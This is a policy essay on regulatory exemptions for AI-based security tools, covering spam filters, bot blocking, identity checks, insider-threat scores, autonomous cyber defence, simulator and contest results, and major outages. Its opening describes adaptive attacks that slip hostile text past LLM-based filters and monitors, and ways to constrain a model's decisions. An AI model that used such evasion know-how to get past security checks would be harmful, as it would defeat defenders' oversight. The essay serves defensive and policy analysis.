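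Filters that look for hostile text have mixed results too. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites a study of tools that take programs apart for analysis. Its filter caught all 20 attacks in one kind of output but only 15 of 24 in another. Of 20 attacks adapted to the filter, 13 got past it.

A better approach is to restrict what the model may decide. In Canale's complete system, a fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts to people regardless of the model's output, and the model can dismiss other alerts only when its reported confidence is high. An adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, though with so few attacks, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as a third. Choi and colleagues recommend checking a file's claims independently, for example by verifying its digital signature, so that the model receives established facts separately from the attacker's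 assertions.

Defenders have also often overestimated how well their own defenses work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine newly published defenses for image classifiers and circumvented seven of them. A useful test needs an attacker who knows about the defense and has time to adapt to it.

### Who tests an exempt product

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness. In effect, this would require tests against these attacks, since a provider could hardly show compliance without them. A vendor whose detector isn't classed as high-risk doesn't have to run these tests under AI law. Colorado's exemption matters less here because the 2026 act doesn't require anyone to test for robustness, though developers of covered technology must document known limitations, which would presumably include a published bypass.

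Supporters of the exemptions can reply that vendors already have a commercial reason to look for weaknesses, because customers buy security products to stop attackers. BlackBerry began fixing its product within three days of the public disclosure. Microsoft sponsored contests in which outsiders attacked learned models, and a firm that tests antivirus products helped plan the first one, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*.

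The 2019 flaw in CylancePROTECT reached customers even though the product's maker was on its sixth generation of models, and an outside firm, Skylight Cyber, found it. Customers then saw three different success rates for the attack, 50%, about 85% and close to 90%, with no agreed test behind them. The contests don't fill this gap, because results for purpose-built models show little about products on sale. Running existing malware through a product doesn't fill it either, because that measures ordinary detection. CylancePROTECT could have scored well on the original versions of the malicious programs that Skylight Cyber altered to get past it.

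Apruzzese and colleagues report that security practitioners have not made defenses against these attacks a priority, because real attackers use simpler methods. That may be a sensible use of a limited budget, but it means supporters of the exemption can't cite the rarity of sophisticated attacks as a reason for relaxed rules and also assume that vendors test thoroughly for them. Competition seems to push vendors to fix published flaws quickly, but it gives buyers little information about unpublished ones.

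A legal duty would not automatically do better, because "appropriate" robustness sets no measurable threshold and a single test before sale would soon be out of date. In 2019 the CERT Coordination Center gave developers more practical advice, which was to keep other detection methods alongside the learned model and to test that model against known kinds of attack. Regulators could build on this by requiring vendors to test the whole product against an adaptive attacker, repeat the test after major updates, and give customers the overall result without details that would help someone copy the attack. The requirement could also cover signature-based products, and it need not place every spam filter under the full set of high-risk duties.

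## Whether security tools make decisions about people

A fraud detector's mistake can deprive someone of a month's income, while a spam filter with the same false positive rate might only make someone miss a newsletter. Yet the second premise of the case for the exemptions is that security tools make no important decisions about anyone.

Some security tools block an event, such as a message, a connection or a file. Others attach a result like "not the account holder" or "likely to steal data" to a person, and somebody then treats that person differently. A proviso to the exemption is supposed to separate the two kinds of tool. Colorado's repealed proviso ended the exemption when a tool was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. California's privacy regulations end it only when a tool replaces human decision-making, so the two tests give different answers when a tool is a substantial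 factor in a consequential decision that a person still makes.

### Spam filters and campaign email

Google (2022) explained in a letter to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Gmail's filter uses the sender's internet address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail, and how users have treated earlier messages. The company was answering a complaint in which three Republican committees argued that Gmail's filtering amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats.

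The complaint rested on an experiment by Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. They opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed up for mail from 236 candidates, and collected 318,108 messages in the last five months of the 2020 campaign and its aftermath. In untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent more Democratic emails to spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%), and Yahoo did too, by about 14 percentage points.

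The researchers then paired Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in topic or in features such as length, links and capital letters. Gmail's gap narrowed in some of these comparisons but stayed above 40 points. User actions had a larger effect. When the researchers repeatedly moved everything in the spam folder back to the inbox, Gmail's spam rate for Republican email fell to 5.3%. Outlook's and Yahoo's filtering hardly changed, so their users had much less power to correct it.

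Google objected that the study ignored senders' domains, authentication and other technical signals, and that new accounts with no history reveal little about how the filter treats real users. Iqbal and colleagues had considered the sending servers but left them out of the matching because both parties mostly used large marketing companies, which seemed unlikely to trigger a filter by themselves. This doesn't fully answer Google's objection, since two campaigns can use the same company and have very different mailing lists. The researchers also wrote that they had no reason to think the email services created the biases deliberately.

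Later evidence points to the lists. Krebs on Security (2025) reports data from an Estonian firm that runs spamtraps, which are addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail. In the last week of July 2025, emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, reached the traps almost four times as often as those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. The data suggest a cause for uneven filtering in 2025, but they don't show that there was no gap in 2020, so Krebs goes too far in calling the 2022 study "debunked".

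*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that filtering during two periods of 2025 cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is more than $800 per donation, so the total presumably includes later gifts from the same donors. The estimate also assumes that donations would otherwise have continued at their normal level.

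The complaints failed anyway. The FEC found that Google "credibly asserts" that it applies the filter neutrally and for a commercial purpose, according to MediaPost's *FEC Throws Out Republicans' Complaint Over Gmail Spam Filter*. The Republican National Committee also sued, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges noted that the committee was not a Gmail user and reasoned that a duty of care toward senders could deter useful spam filtering. They did not decide whether the filter was biased, and their ruling sets no precedent.

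Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, objects that every spam filter is "biased", because filtering means treating some mail worse. That is true, but it doesn't explain why similar emails from two parties fared so differently. A new Gmail program may help explain the difference. From September 2026, campaigns can reach inboxes more easily if they register their domains and users mark less than 0.3% of their emails as spam, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). If, among campaigns that met these conditions, Republican mail still went to spam at a higher rate, mailing practices would be a less convincing explanation.

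Neither proviso would end the exemption here. A campaign that loses donations has not lost a job, a home or a loan. For the purposes of these laws, the second premise is true of spam filters, though their combined effect on politics may be large. Lawmakers worried about that effect would need a rule on political communication, since a right to appeal individual decisions would not address it.

### Filters that turn visitors away

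Many websites use a filter to keep out automated visitors, or bots. The filter commonly checks the reputation of the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If other traffic from that address has looked malicious, the filter may block the visitor, slow their connection or make them solve a puzzle.

A mobile carrier may put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one IP address, so a filter that blocks the address because of a single infected phone may turn away many other customers. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) used traffic data from a large content delivery network, a company that distributes websites' content around the world. It found that more than 40% of traffic came from less than 2% of active addresses, and it attributes much of this to sharing on this scale. The figures show how many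 people such a mistake could affect, though not how often filters make it.

Some websites block people who use Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak et al., 2016) tested the 1,000 most popular websites and found that 3.67% blocked Tor visitors. Some sites had chosen to block Tor, while others used filters that responded to one visitor's abuse by blocking everyone who came through the same computer. The study counted only blocks on home pages, so it missed sites that let Tor visitors read but not log in.

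*The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) attributes the problem to a division of labor in which one company maintains the list of bad addresses, another decides to use it, and neither is accountable to the person who is blocked. The paper argues that people must then give up some privacy to keep a good reputation with companies they never chose to deal with.

Website owners can reply that they have no practical alternative during an attack, when millions of requests may arrive in minutes. A blocked visitor can often switch from Wi-Fi to a mobile connection and try again. The filter also has no information about the visitor except an IP address and some technical details, so the block is hard to describe as a judgment of that person.

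How a proviso would treat the block depends on the website. Blocking a reader from a news site involves no consequential decision. But if a filter blocks someone from a state's unemployment portal or a landlord's application page on the last day to apply, it has arguably denied them access to benefits or housing, and Colorado's repealed proviso might then have ended the exemption. California's would be harder to apply, because no human ever decided who could load a page, so it isn't clear what the software replaced.

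The usual duties would also be hard to carry out. A website can't send an explanation to someone it hasn't identified, and collecting names from everyone it blocks would make the privacy problem worse. A more useful rule would require sites that offer essential services to give blocked visitors another way in, such as a puzzle to solve or a staffed phone line.

### Face and document checks

Identity verification assesses a person from the start. Someone who opens a bank account online may have to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. The software checks whether the document looks genuine, whether a live person is in front of the camera, and whether the two faces match closely enough. If the score is below a threshold, the software refuses the applicant or asks for another attempt.

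It can make two kinds of error. In a false match, or false positive, it accepts an impostor, and the victim is the person whose identity the impostor uses. In a false non-match, or false negative, it refuses the rightful applicant. (A detector's false positive is the error that harms an innocent person directly, so the labels work the other way round here.)

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms for NIST, a US government agency, and found that error rates differed between demographic groups. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, many algorithms had the highest false match rates among West African, East African and East Asian people and the lowest among Eastern Europeans, although some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian people. False non-match rates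 varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three. The best algorithms showed far smaller differences than the rest.

That test covered only face matching. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested the whole process of checking a document and a selfie in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (2024), a later study supported by the US General Services Administration. They had 3,991 people try five commercial products. Two products treated all groups alike within the margin of error, though one of these refused about 10.5% of legitimate users, plus or minus 4.5 points. A third product refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

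A product can therefore treat groups equally and still make many errors. A bank that bought the product with the 10.5% rate could truthfully advertise it as fair while turning away about one honest customer in ten. Face recognition has improved since these tests, so current products may do better, but a buyer would need test results for the complete product, including its document check, to confirm that.

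Vendors can point out that a refusal is rarely final, because the applicant can find better light, try another document or ask for a person to check. This is a good argument where such help is available in time. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost access to the Uber Eats app in 2021 after repeated selfie checks and a message about "continued mismatches". He brought a discrimination claim with support from the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission, and Uber settled it in 2024. Uber maintained that people reviewed such cases, and it denied that facial recognition had caused the loss of access. The settlement did not resolve that dispute, but a login check can clearly determine whether someone works.

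A broad proviso would cover a refusal that deprives someone of a bank account or a job. California's would cover it if the software refused the person without real human review.

### The EU's exemptions for biometrics

The AI Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The list excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Recital 54, in the Act's preamble, adds that biometric systems intended solely to enable cybersecurity and personal data protection measures should not count as high-risk.

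In paragraphs 136 to 141 of its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission explains where it would draw the line, and it gives many examples there and in the lists that follow:

| Use of biometrics | High-risk as remote identification? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A border gate compares a traveler's face with the passport chip | No | It only confirms a claimed identity |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database | Yes | It goes beyond verification |
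| A face scan admits listed people to a power plant | No | They present themselves to gain entry |
| A scan at a stadium entrance looks for banned fans | No | Fans actively step in front of the camera |
| Cameras in the stadium's walls and ceilings identify offenders after an incident | Yes | Visitors take no active part |
| Software finds who typed a fraudulent message by matching typing rhythm | Yes | The typist takes no active part |

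The examples go beyond the verification described in paragraph 136, which is a one-to-one comparison with data on the person's own device or document, or in an encrypted database to which only the person holds the key. The power plant compares each face with a list of authorized people, and the stadium looks for banned fans instead of confirming who someone claims to be. The European Commission treats both as outside the class because the identification isn't remote. A company that stores its employees' face data centrally and uses it for logins would probably fall outside it for the same reason.

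The draft says little about recital 54 and gives only one example, a system whose sole purpose is to anonymize personal data. The word "solely" in the recital is an important limit. An employer that used a face login both to protect accounts and to record when staff arrived could not rely on the recital. The separate exclusion for verification might still free the employer from high-risk duties for the login.

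Verification is excluded because it probably has a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with remote identification, which can scan crowds without their knowledge. This is a convincing argument about surveillance, but it does not address wrongful refusal, the main risk to someone logging in to a bank. The Commission lists that login among its examples of systems outside the class, and it stays outside whether the software wrongly refuses one customer in a thousand or one in ten.

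Another part of the high-risk list could still cover a face check. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, several AI components count as one system if together they materially influence a decision in a listed area, such as eligibility for public benefits. Paragraph 76 excludes procedural functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the assessment of the individual case. An agency could argue that its login page is separate from its assessment of claims. The draft does not address people who can't get past the login page and so never have a claim assessed.

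### Insider-threat scores

Companies monitor staff for theft and sabotage with tools that learn how each employee normally behaves. The software records logins, downloads, printing and email. It compares each day's activity with the employee's past activity and with that of colleagues in similar jobs, then combines the differences into a risk score. Some products also use personnel information, such as a bad review or a resignation. An accounts clerk who has given notice and downloads three years of invoices at midnight would probably receive a high score.

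Real insiders are rare, so the arithmetic that makes most network alerts false applies to people too. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 employees steal data in a given year, and that its tool flags nine of them along with 1% of everyone else. It flags about 109 people, of whom 100 are innocent. (These numbers are invented. Companies seldom publish records of real cases, and researchers often use synthetic data, such as Carnegie Mellon University's simulated company, so reliable error rates are hard to find.)

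Security teams would object that they use a score only to decide where to look, and that ignoring a sudden mass download would be negligent. That justifies the alert, but the argument doesn't extend to a manager who is already unsure about an employee and treats the score as the deciding reason for dismissal. Colorado's repealed proviso would have ended the exemption once the manager used the score that way, while California's would leave it in place if the manager's review met the state's standard for human involvement.

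EU law is stricter about this use. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms or termination of work, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. The Act has no general exemption for security tools that monitor employees. Vendors can rarely rely on its recital on cybersecurity, because the recital concerns biometric systems and most insider-threat tools score network activity.

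The European Commission's *Employment* page doesn't include an insider-threat tool among its examples, but several examples are close. A background-check system that labels job applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk" is classed as high-risk even if a person formally reviews each file. So is a system that suspends a tutor's account when ratings fall, because the Commission reads "termination" to include any decision that deprives a worker of continued engagement. On that reading, security software that locks a courier out of a delivery app for a month could be treated like software that dismisses workers, provided that suspending workers is part of its intended purpose.

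A vendor would prefer to compare its product with the parcel tracker on the same page, which falls outside the class because it looks for delivery errors and monitors workers only incidentally. That comparison works for a tool that reports unusual file copying without ranking anyone. It is much weaker for a product whose main screen lists employees in order of risk, because that product's purpose is to evaluate their behavior.

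Adding a human reviewer would not take such a product out of the class. The European Commission states in the draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that a system that profiles people cannot use the exception for minor tasks. In California, by contrast, a competent reviewer keeps the software outside the rules.

Whether the Act bans a monitoring tool can also depend on the data it uses. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, and the draft treats inferring emotions from typing rhythm as a use of biometric data. Inferring anger from the words of an email does not use biometric data, so it apparently falls outside the ban. An employer could therefore be forbidden to look for resentment in how employees type but allowed to look for it in what they write. A system that analyzes what they write could still be high-risk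 if it evaluated workers.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

Fraud detection can affect people more severely than any of these tools. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that checked benefit claims for fraud by comparing them with employers' records. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have been earning and claiming at the same time.

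When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record fraud automatically. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and it could seize wages and tax refunds.

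The state stopped the fully automatic decisions in 2015 and later reviewed the cases. The agency announced in August 2017 that 85% of 40,195 automatic fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part, for a total of about 44,000 mistaken accusations in under two years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

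Supporters of a fraud exemption can fairly say that MiDAS was not a typical security product. Its designers treated people who didn't respond as guilty, which a bank's fraud team would not normally do over a suspicious card payment. The bank stops the payment, texts the customer and releases the money when the customer replies. Legislators probably had something closer to this in mind.

These arguments only support exempting the blocking of a payment, but an exemption for "fraud prevention" could also cover the accusation that follows. Under wording like Colorado's, an agency could argue that a system like MiDAS is a monitoring control against fraud, and the claimant could answer that punishing past claims isn't prevention. A proviso excluding consequential decisions from the exemption would settle the dispute, because taking away benefits is a consequential decision on any reading.

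The results also show why the type of proviso matters. A test based only on whether software replaced a human decision would cover the 40,195 automatic findings but might miss many of the 22,589 others, almost half of which were wrong. Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Staff involvement plainly did not protect people well enough to justify removing every other safeguard. California's test requires a qualified reviewer who examines the evidence, which is much more than "some part", but an accused person would find it hard to prove which kind of review took place.

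The EU exempts fraud detection more narrowly. Its high-risk list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from the entry on creditworthiness, but has no fraud exception in the entry on AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. A version of MiDAS built on a learned model would therefore probably be high-risk. The original largely followed fixed rules, so it might not have counted as an AI system. US definitions of automated decision-making technology would cover both versions. This is an advantage of regulating the decision rather than the method, though an exemption could remove it.

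### When a blocked event becomes a judgment

The distinction between events and people is useful for a single message or connection, but it becomes unreliable when software keeps a record of past events. A filter that blocks one email has acted on an event. But if it lowers the sender's reputation each time, that reputation soon determines how it treats everything the sender writes. An insider-threat score likewise adds up small events that meant little individually.

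Timing can have the same effect without any record, as it did for the job applicant locked out on the night of a deadline. The login tool can't distinguish this applicant from one with weeks to spare, and its designer may never have considered the difference.

A security tool's results can also be used to assess people. For example, somebody may send an antivirus alert about a file to the personnel department, which then treats it as information about the employee who opened the file. The software is the same in both uses, so neither its name nor its technical design can show whether it is being used to make decisions about people.

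Several steps that each look harmless can also do harm in combination. Suppose a spam filter hides an agency's questionnaire, a login tool then blocks the claimant from answering late, and a fraud system treats the lack of an answer as an admission. A legislator looking at each product separately might reasonably exempt the first two. The Commission's draft rule on combined systems deals with components that someone has configured for a shared purpose, so it would not naturally cover an email service, an identity vendor and a state agency that don't know each other's settings.

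A proviso therefore works better if it depends on how somebody used the output and still applies when a person signs the final decision. The main argument against such a broad test is that vendors can't know which alert will end up in a disciplinary file. Lawmakers could address most of that concern by placing the duties to notify, explain and review on the organization that makes the decision. An employer that dismisses the clerk because of an antivirus alert would have to disclose the alert and let the clerk challenge it. The antivirus company would have to do little more than document what its alerts mean and how they can be wrong.

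## What autonomous cyber defence does, and what tests and outages show

Security software increasingly acts on its own alerts by disconnecting a computer, disabling an account or changing a program. A mistake can then harm people who were not the subject of any decision, such as the customers of a shop whose tills stop working. The third premise of the case for the exemptions is that such mistakes cause no physical harm and are easy to undo.

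### From alert to autonomous response

Suppose the clerk's computer starts sending data to an unfamiliar server at midnight. Security software can respond with more or less autonomy:

1. It raises an alert, and an analyst works out what is happening.
2. It also recommends isolating the computer, and the analyst does so if the advice seems right.
3. It prepares the isolation and carries it out once the analyst approves.
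4. It isolates the computer immediately and informs the analyst afterwards. This is autonomous response.

A company can choose a different level for each kind of machine, for example requiring approval for servers but not for laptops. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) predicts that companies will prefer fully autonomous tools and give up human oversight. The paper is about agents that test networks by attacking them, but a short-staffed security team would feel the same pressure to give up oversight.

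Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that companies already automate responses without AI, using fixed scripts called playbooks that isolate or wipe a machine when a signature matches. They know of no working product that learned when to respond through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A law that regulated only learned models would therefore miss much of the autonomous response now in use.

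### What each action can break

Most security products choose from a few basic actions, each of which can go wrong in its own way:

| Action | What a mistake can break | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a file, message or connection | An invoice doesn't arrive, or a supplier's system can't place an order | Remove the block and send the item again |
| Isolate a computer | The clerk can't work. If the computer is a server, everyone who depends on it stops too | Reconnect it, possibly by hand |
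| Disable an account | A person can't log in, and any programs that use the account fail | Enable it again and restart the programs |
| Patch a program | The program crashes, or other software that relied on its old behavior stops working | Reinstall the old version, if the machine still starts |

Some products can also restore a computer from a clean copy. This removes the malware but permanently deletes any work saved since the copy was made.

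An administrator can reverse most of the other actions in minutes, which is the best evidence for the third premise. But this doesn't undo the consequences, and how serious they are depends much more on what the machine is used for than on the action. Isolating a laptop in an accounts office delays some payments, while isolating the same model on a hospital ward might prevent a doctor from seeing a patient's test results.

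### When a wrong block is worth the risk

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing between acting and waiting. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C_block the cost of acting on a harmless event and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because it does harm only if the alert is false. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

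p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The detector in the earlier example had a precision of 2%, because real attacks were rare among the events it checked. Under the rule, with p = 0.02, blocking is justified only if a missed attack (C_miss) does more than 49 times as much harm as a wrong block (C_block).

For the clerk's laptop, that may well be true. If isolating it by mistake costs $200 in lost work, the company should isolate it when a missed attack would cost more than $9,800, and ransomware can easily cost more than that. If isolating the payroll server on payday costs $50,000, the missed attack would have to cost more than $2.45 million, so the same alert can justify isolating the laptop but not the server. (All the dollar figures in this example are invented.)

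The rule treats a correct block as harmless. Rice and colleagues note that response actions are disruptive even on a compromised machine, since its user still has to stop work. Counting that disruption raises the ratio only from 49 to 50. The rule also needs p to be a real probability, which is a more serious difficulty. A detector's score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance of an attack unless the vendor has checked the scores against what happened on a similar network.

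The company can also ask a person to check first. Suppose a missed attack on the laptop would cost $10,000, an analyst's review costs $20, and the analyst always judges correctly. If the attacker does a tenth of the damage during the delay, reviewing costs $20 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $40 on average. Isolating the laptop at once costs $196, and ignoring the alert costs $200. But if the attack finishes before the analyst looks, reviewing costs $220 and is the worst choice. The argument for autonomous response is therefore strongest for fast attacks when nobody is on duty.

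Another weakness of the rule, and one that matters for law, is that the company that would suffer the attack sets the threshold, but a wrong block often harms other people. When a login tool locks out a job applicant, the applicant loses the chance of a job, while the employer loses only one candidate among many. An employer that considers only its own losses will block too readily, and neither competition nor better software gives it much reason to block less.

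### Simulated networks

Researchers test learned response mainly in simulators, because they can't let an untrained agent practice on a working network during a real attack. The best-known simulations are the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes how the organizers supply scripted attackers, called red agents, and contestants train a blue agent to defend a network against them.

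The networks are small. The one in the second challenge had 13 computers, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), and the defender received four bits of information about each computer at every step. A real intrusion detector receives far more data, most of it irrelevant.

A defender in these games starts at zero and loses points when something goes wrong. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a winning agent's results over 1,000 games against each attacker. In games of 100 steps, the agent averaged −8.09 against an attacker that headed straight for the most important server and −4.58 against a less direct one. The simulator deducts 10 points for each step the attacker controls that server, and the paper concludes that on average this never happened. But the average doesn't rule out a rare disaster, because an agent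 that defended perfectly in 99 games and lost the server for 80 steps in the hundredth would also average about −8.

The agents may also have learned to beat particular opponents. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the designers of the first challenge's winning agent trained one policy against each of the two active attackers, then trained a third to choose between those two policies. Defenders outside the contest don't have a list of the attackers they might face.

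Rice and colleagues measured how much this matters in the fourth challenge, in which a team of agents defends a larger company network. They ran the two defenders usually used for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and closely reproduced their published scores. Then they changed the attacker so that it took control of machines faster and spent more time disrupting the ones it held, using the same set of actions as before. Both defenders lost about six times as many points, with KEEP's score falling from about −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843.

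KEEP also made many unnecessary repairs. By its own criterion, only 45.6% of its restorations were justified, compared with 65.2% for a simple handwritten rule. The simulator deducts one point for every restoration, a penalty that the challenge's reward tables don't list, and these deductions accounted for 41.4% of KEEP's losses. It separately deducts points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service. A defender trained with these penalties learns the simulator's weighting of wrong blocks against missed attacks, which may be very different from a hospital's.

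Small differences in score mean little. Two identical copies of KEEP scored up to 14.9 points apart on the same set of games, because the agent makes some of its choices at random. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Patching has had a more realistic public test. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years and held the final in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws the organizers had planted, then wrote patches. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction. The systems scored points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and fixing it, and for speed and accuracy.

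According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. They patched 43, or 68%, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Early reports of the final gave lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. These results combine all the systems, so a customer with only one of them would have found fewer flaws.

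The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total spending at $359,000, or about $152 for each successful result, such as a proof or a patch.

This is strong evidence that AI can repair software without help, and models have improved considerably since. But each system's task ended when it submitted a patch. DARPA passed the findings about real flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the programs, who could examine them before changing anything. An autonomous product that installed its own patches on a customer's machines would skip that check. A patch can remove a flaw and still break something the contest's tests didn't cover, such as an old program that depends on the faulty behavior.

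### Practice networks and real use

Experiments on practice networks, known as ranges, come closer to real conditions because they use working machines. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tested a defender on ranges that combined office computers with operational technology (computers that control physical equipment). Fixed rules handled threats with unmistakable signs, and a language model connected weaker clues from several machines over time. Adding the model let the defender contain attacks that the rules alone could not, without making it worse at those the rules already handled.

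*BlueSTAR* also introduces a scoring method that counts the damage the defender causes, weighted by what matters most at the site. A defender that stops an attack by shutting down half the factory would no longer get full marks. This is clearly better than counting only the attacks that a product contains, though the weights still depend on someone's judgement of which machines matter.

Independent evidence from networks in daily use is scarce. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, May 2026), by six government agencies from five countries, reports that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense. It illustrates the risks with invented scenarios, gives no error rates, and warns that current methods of evaluating agents only partly capture real conditions. Customers and regulators therefore can't easily tell how often a deployed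 agent isolates the wrong machine, and neither supporters nor critics of the exemptions can cite a track record to support their case.

### Three outages

Outages give better evidence about what happens when widely used security software fails. Faulty updates or configuration, rather than a model misjudging an attack, caused the three outages below. These outages still test the third premise because they show how far a mistake in this kind of software can spread and how long repairs take.

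#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows so it can detect malware as soon as a computer starts. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection content that required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that trying to read the missing input crashed the whole computer. Earlier content of the same type had worked because it accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to check it. The company's tests missed the problem because they also accepted any value for that input.

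CrowdStrike withdrew the content update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines, which were seriously disrupted.

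CrowdStrike could easily withdraw the content, but that didn't repair the computers that were already crashing every time they restarted, and those were hard for customers to fix. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers online with CrowdStrike's software was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

The faulty content was a set of rules that CrowdStrike describes as "separate and distinct" from its AI detection, so a law covering only learned models might not have applied to the part that failed. CrowdStrike sent this content to everyone at once. It now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

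#### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks and bots. A machine-learning model scores every request for signs that it came from a bot. A file lists the features the model uses, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its entire network every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot.

On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled a file used by Cloudflare's bot detector with duplicate entries. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that carries customers' traffic failed along with the bot detector (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to many websites saw only an error page.

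On an older part of the network, traffic continued but every request received a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, even though the model had received no usable data and had not classified them as bots. Most website owners who weren't already logged in couldn't reach Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because its login page depended on another security tool that had also failed.

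The network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file alternated, so engineers first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

The next outage, on 5 December 2025, began when Cloudflare changed its firewall to catch attacks on a newly disclosed flaw in React, a common tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The company introduced the main change gradually, but engineers also switched off an internal testing tool through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had existed for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

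After the November outage, Cloudflare told customers it would stop single updates from causing such widespread failures, but it hadn't finished the work by the time of the December outage. Two weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was putting this work ahead of everything else.

#### What the outages mean for the third premise

Security software needs fast updates because attackers change their methods, but fast updates also spread mistakes. An autonomous agent would have the same problem. If thousands of customers used the same agent and a new version misclassified a common accounting program as malware, the agent could in a single morning isolate every customer computer running that program.

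The cost rule doesn't capture this, because it is applied to one alert at a time. Hospital staff can use another laptop if one is isolated by mistake, but they have no spare if every laptop is isolated. The total harm is then much greater than the harm from one mistake multiplied by the number of laptops.

Supporters of the exemptions can reply that these were ordinary engineering faults, and that staged releases would have limited the damage without any law on AI. This is a fair point about the cause, and rules written for learned models would be an odd way to prevent a mismatch between 20 inputs and 21. But the reply doesn't show that errors are easily undone, only that other rules might be better at preventing them.

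The vendor also has to decide what its product does when it breaks. Cloudflare plans to make more of its software "fail open", which means returning to a version known to work or letting traffic through without a score. That keeps websites running but can also let attackers through during the fault. A product that fails closed blocks both attackers and legitimate users. A news site would probably prefer to fail open and a bank might prefer to fail closed, so a single setting is likely to be wrong for some customers.

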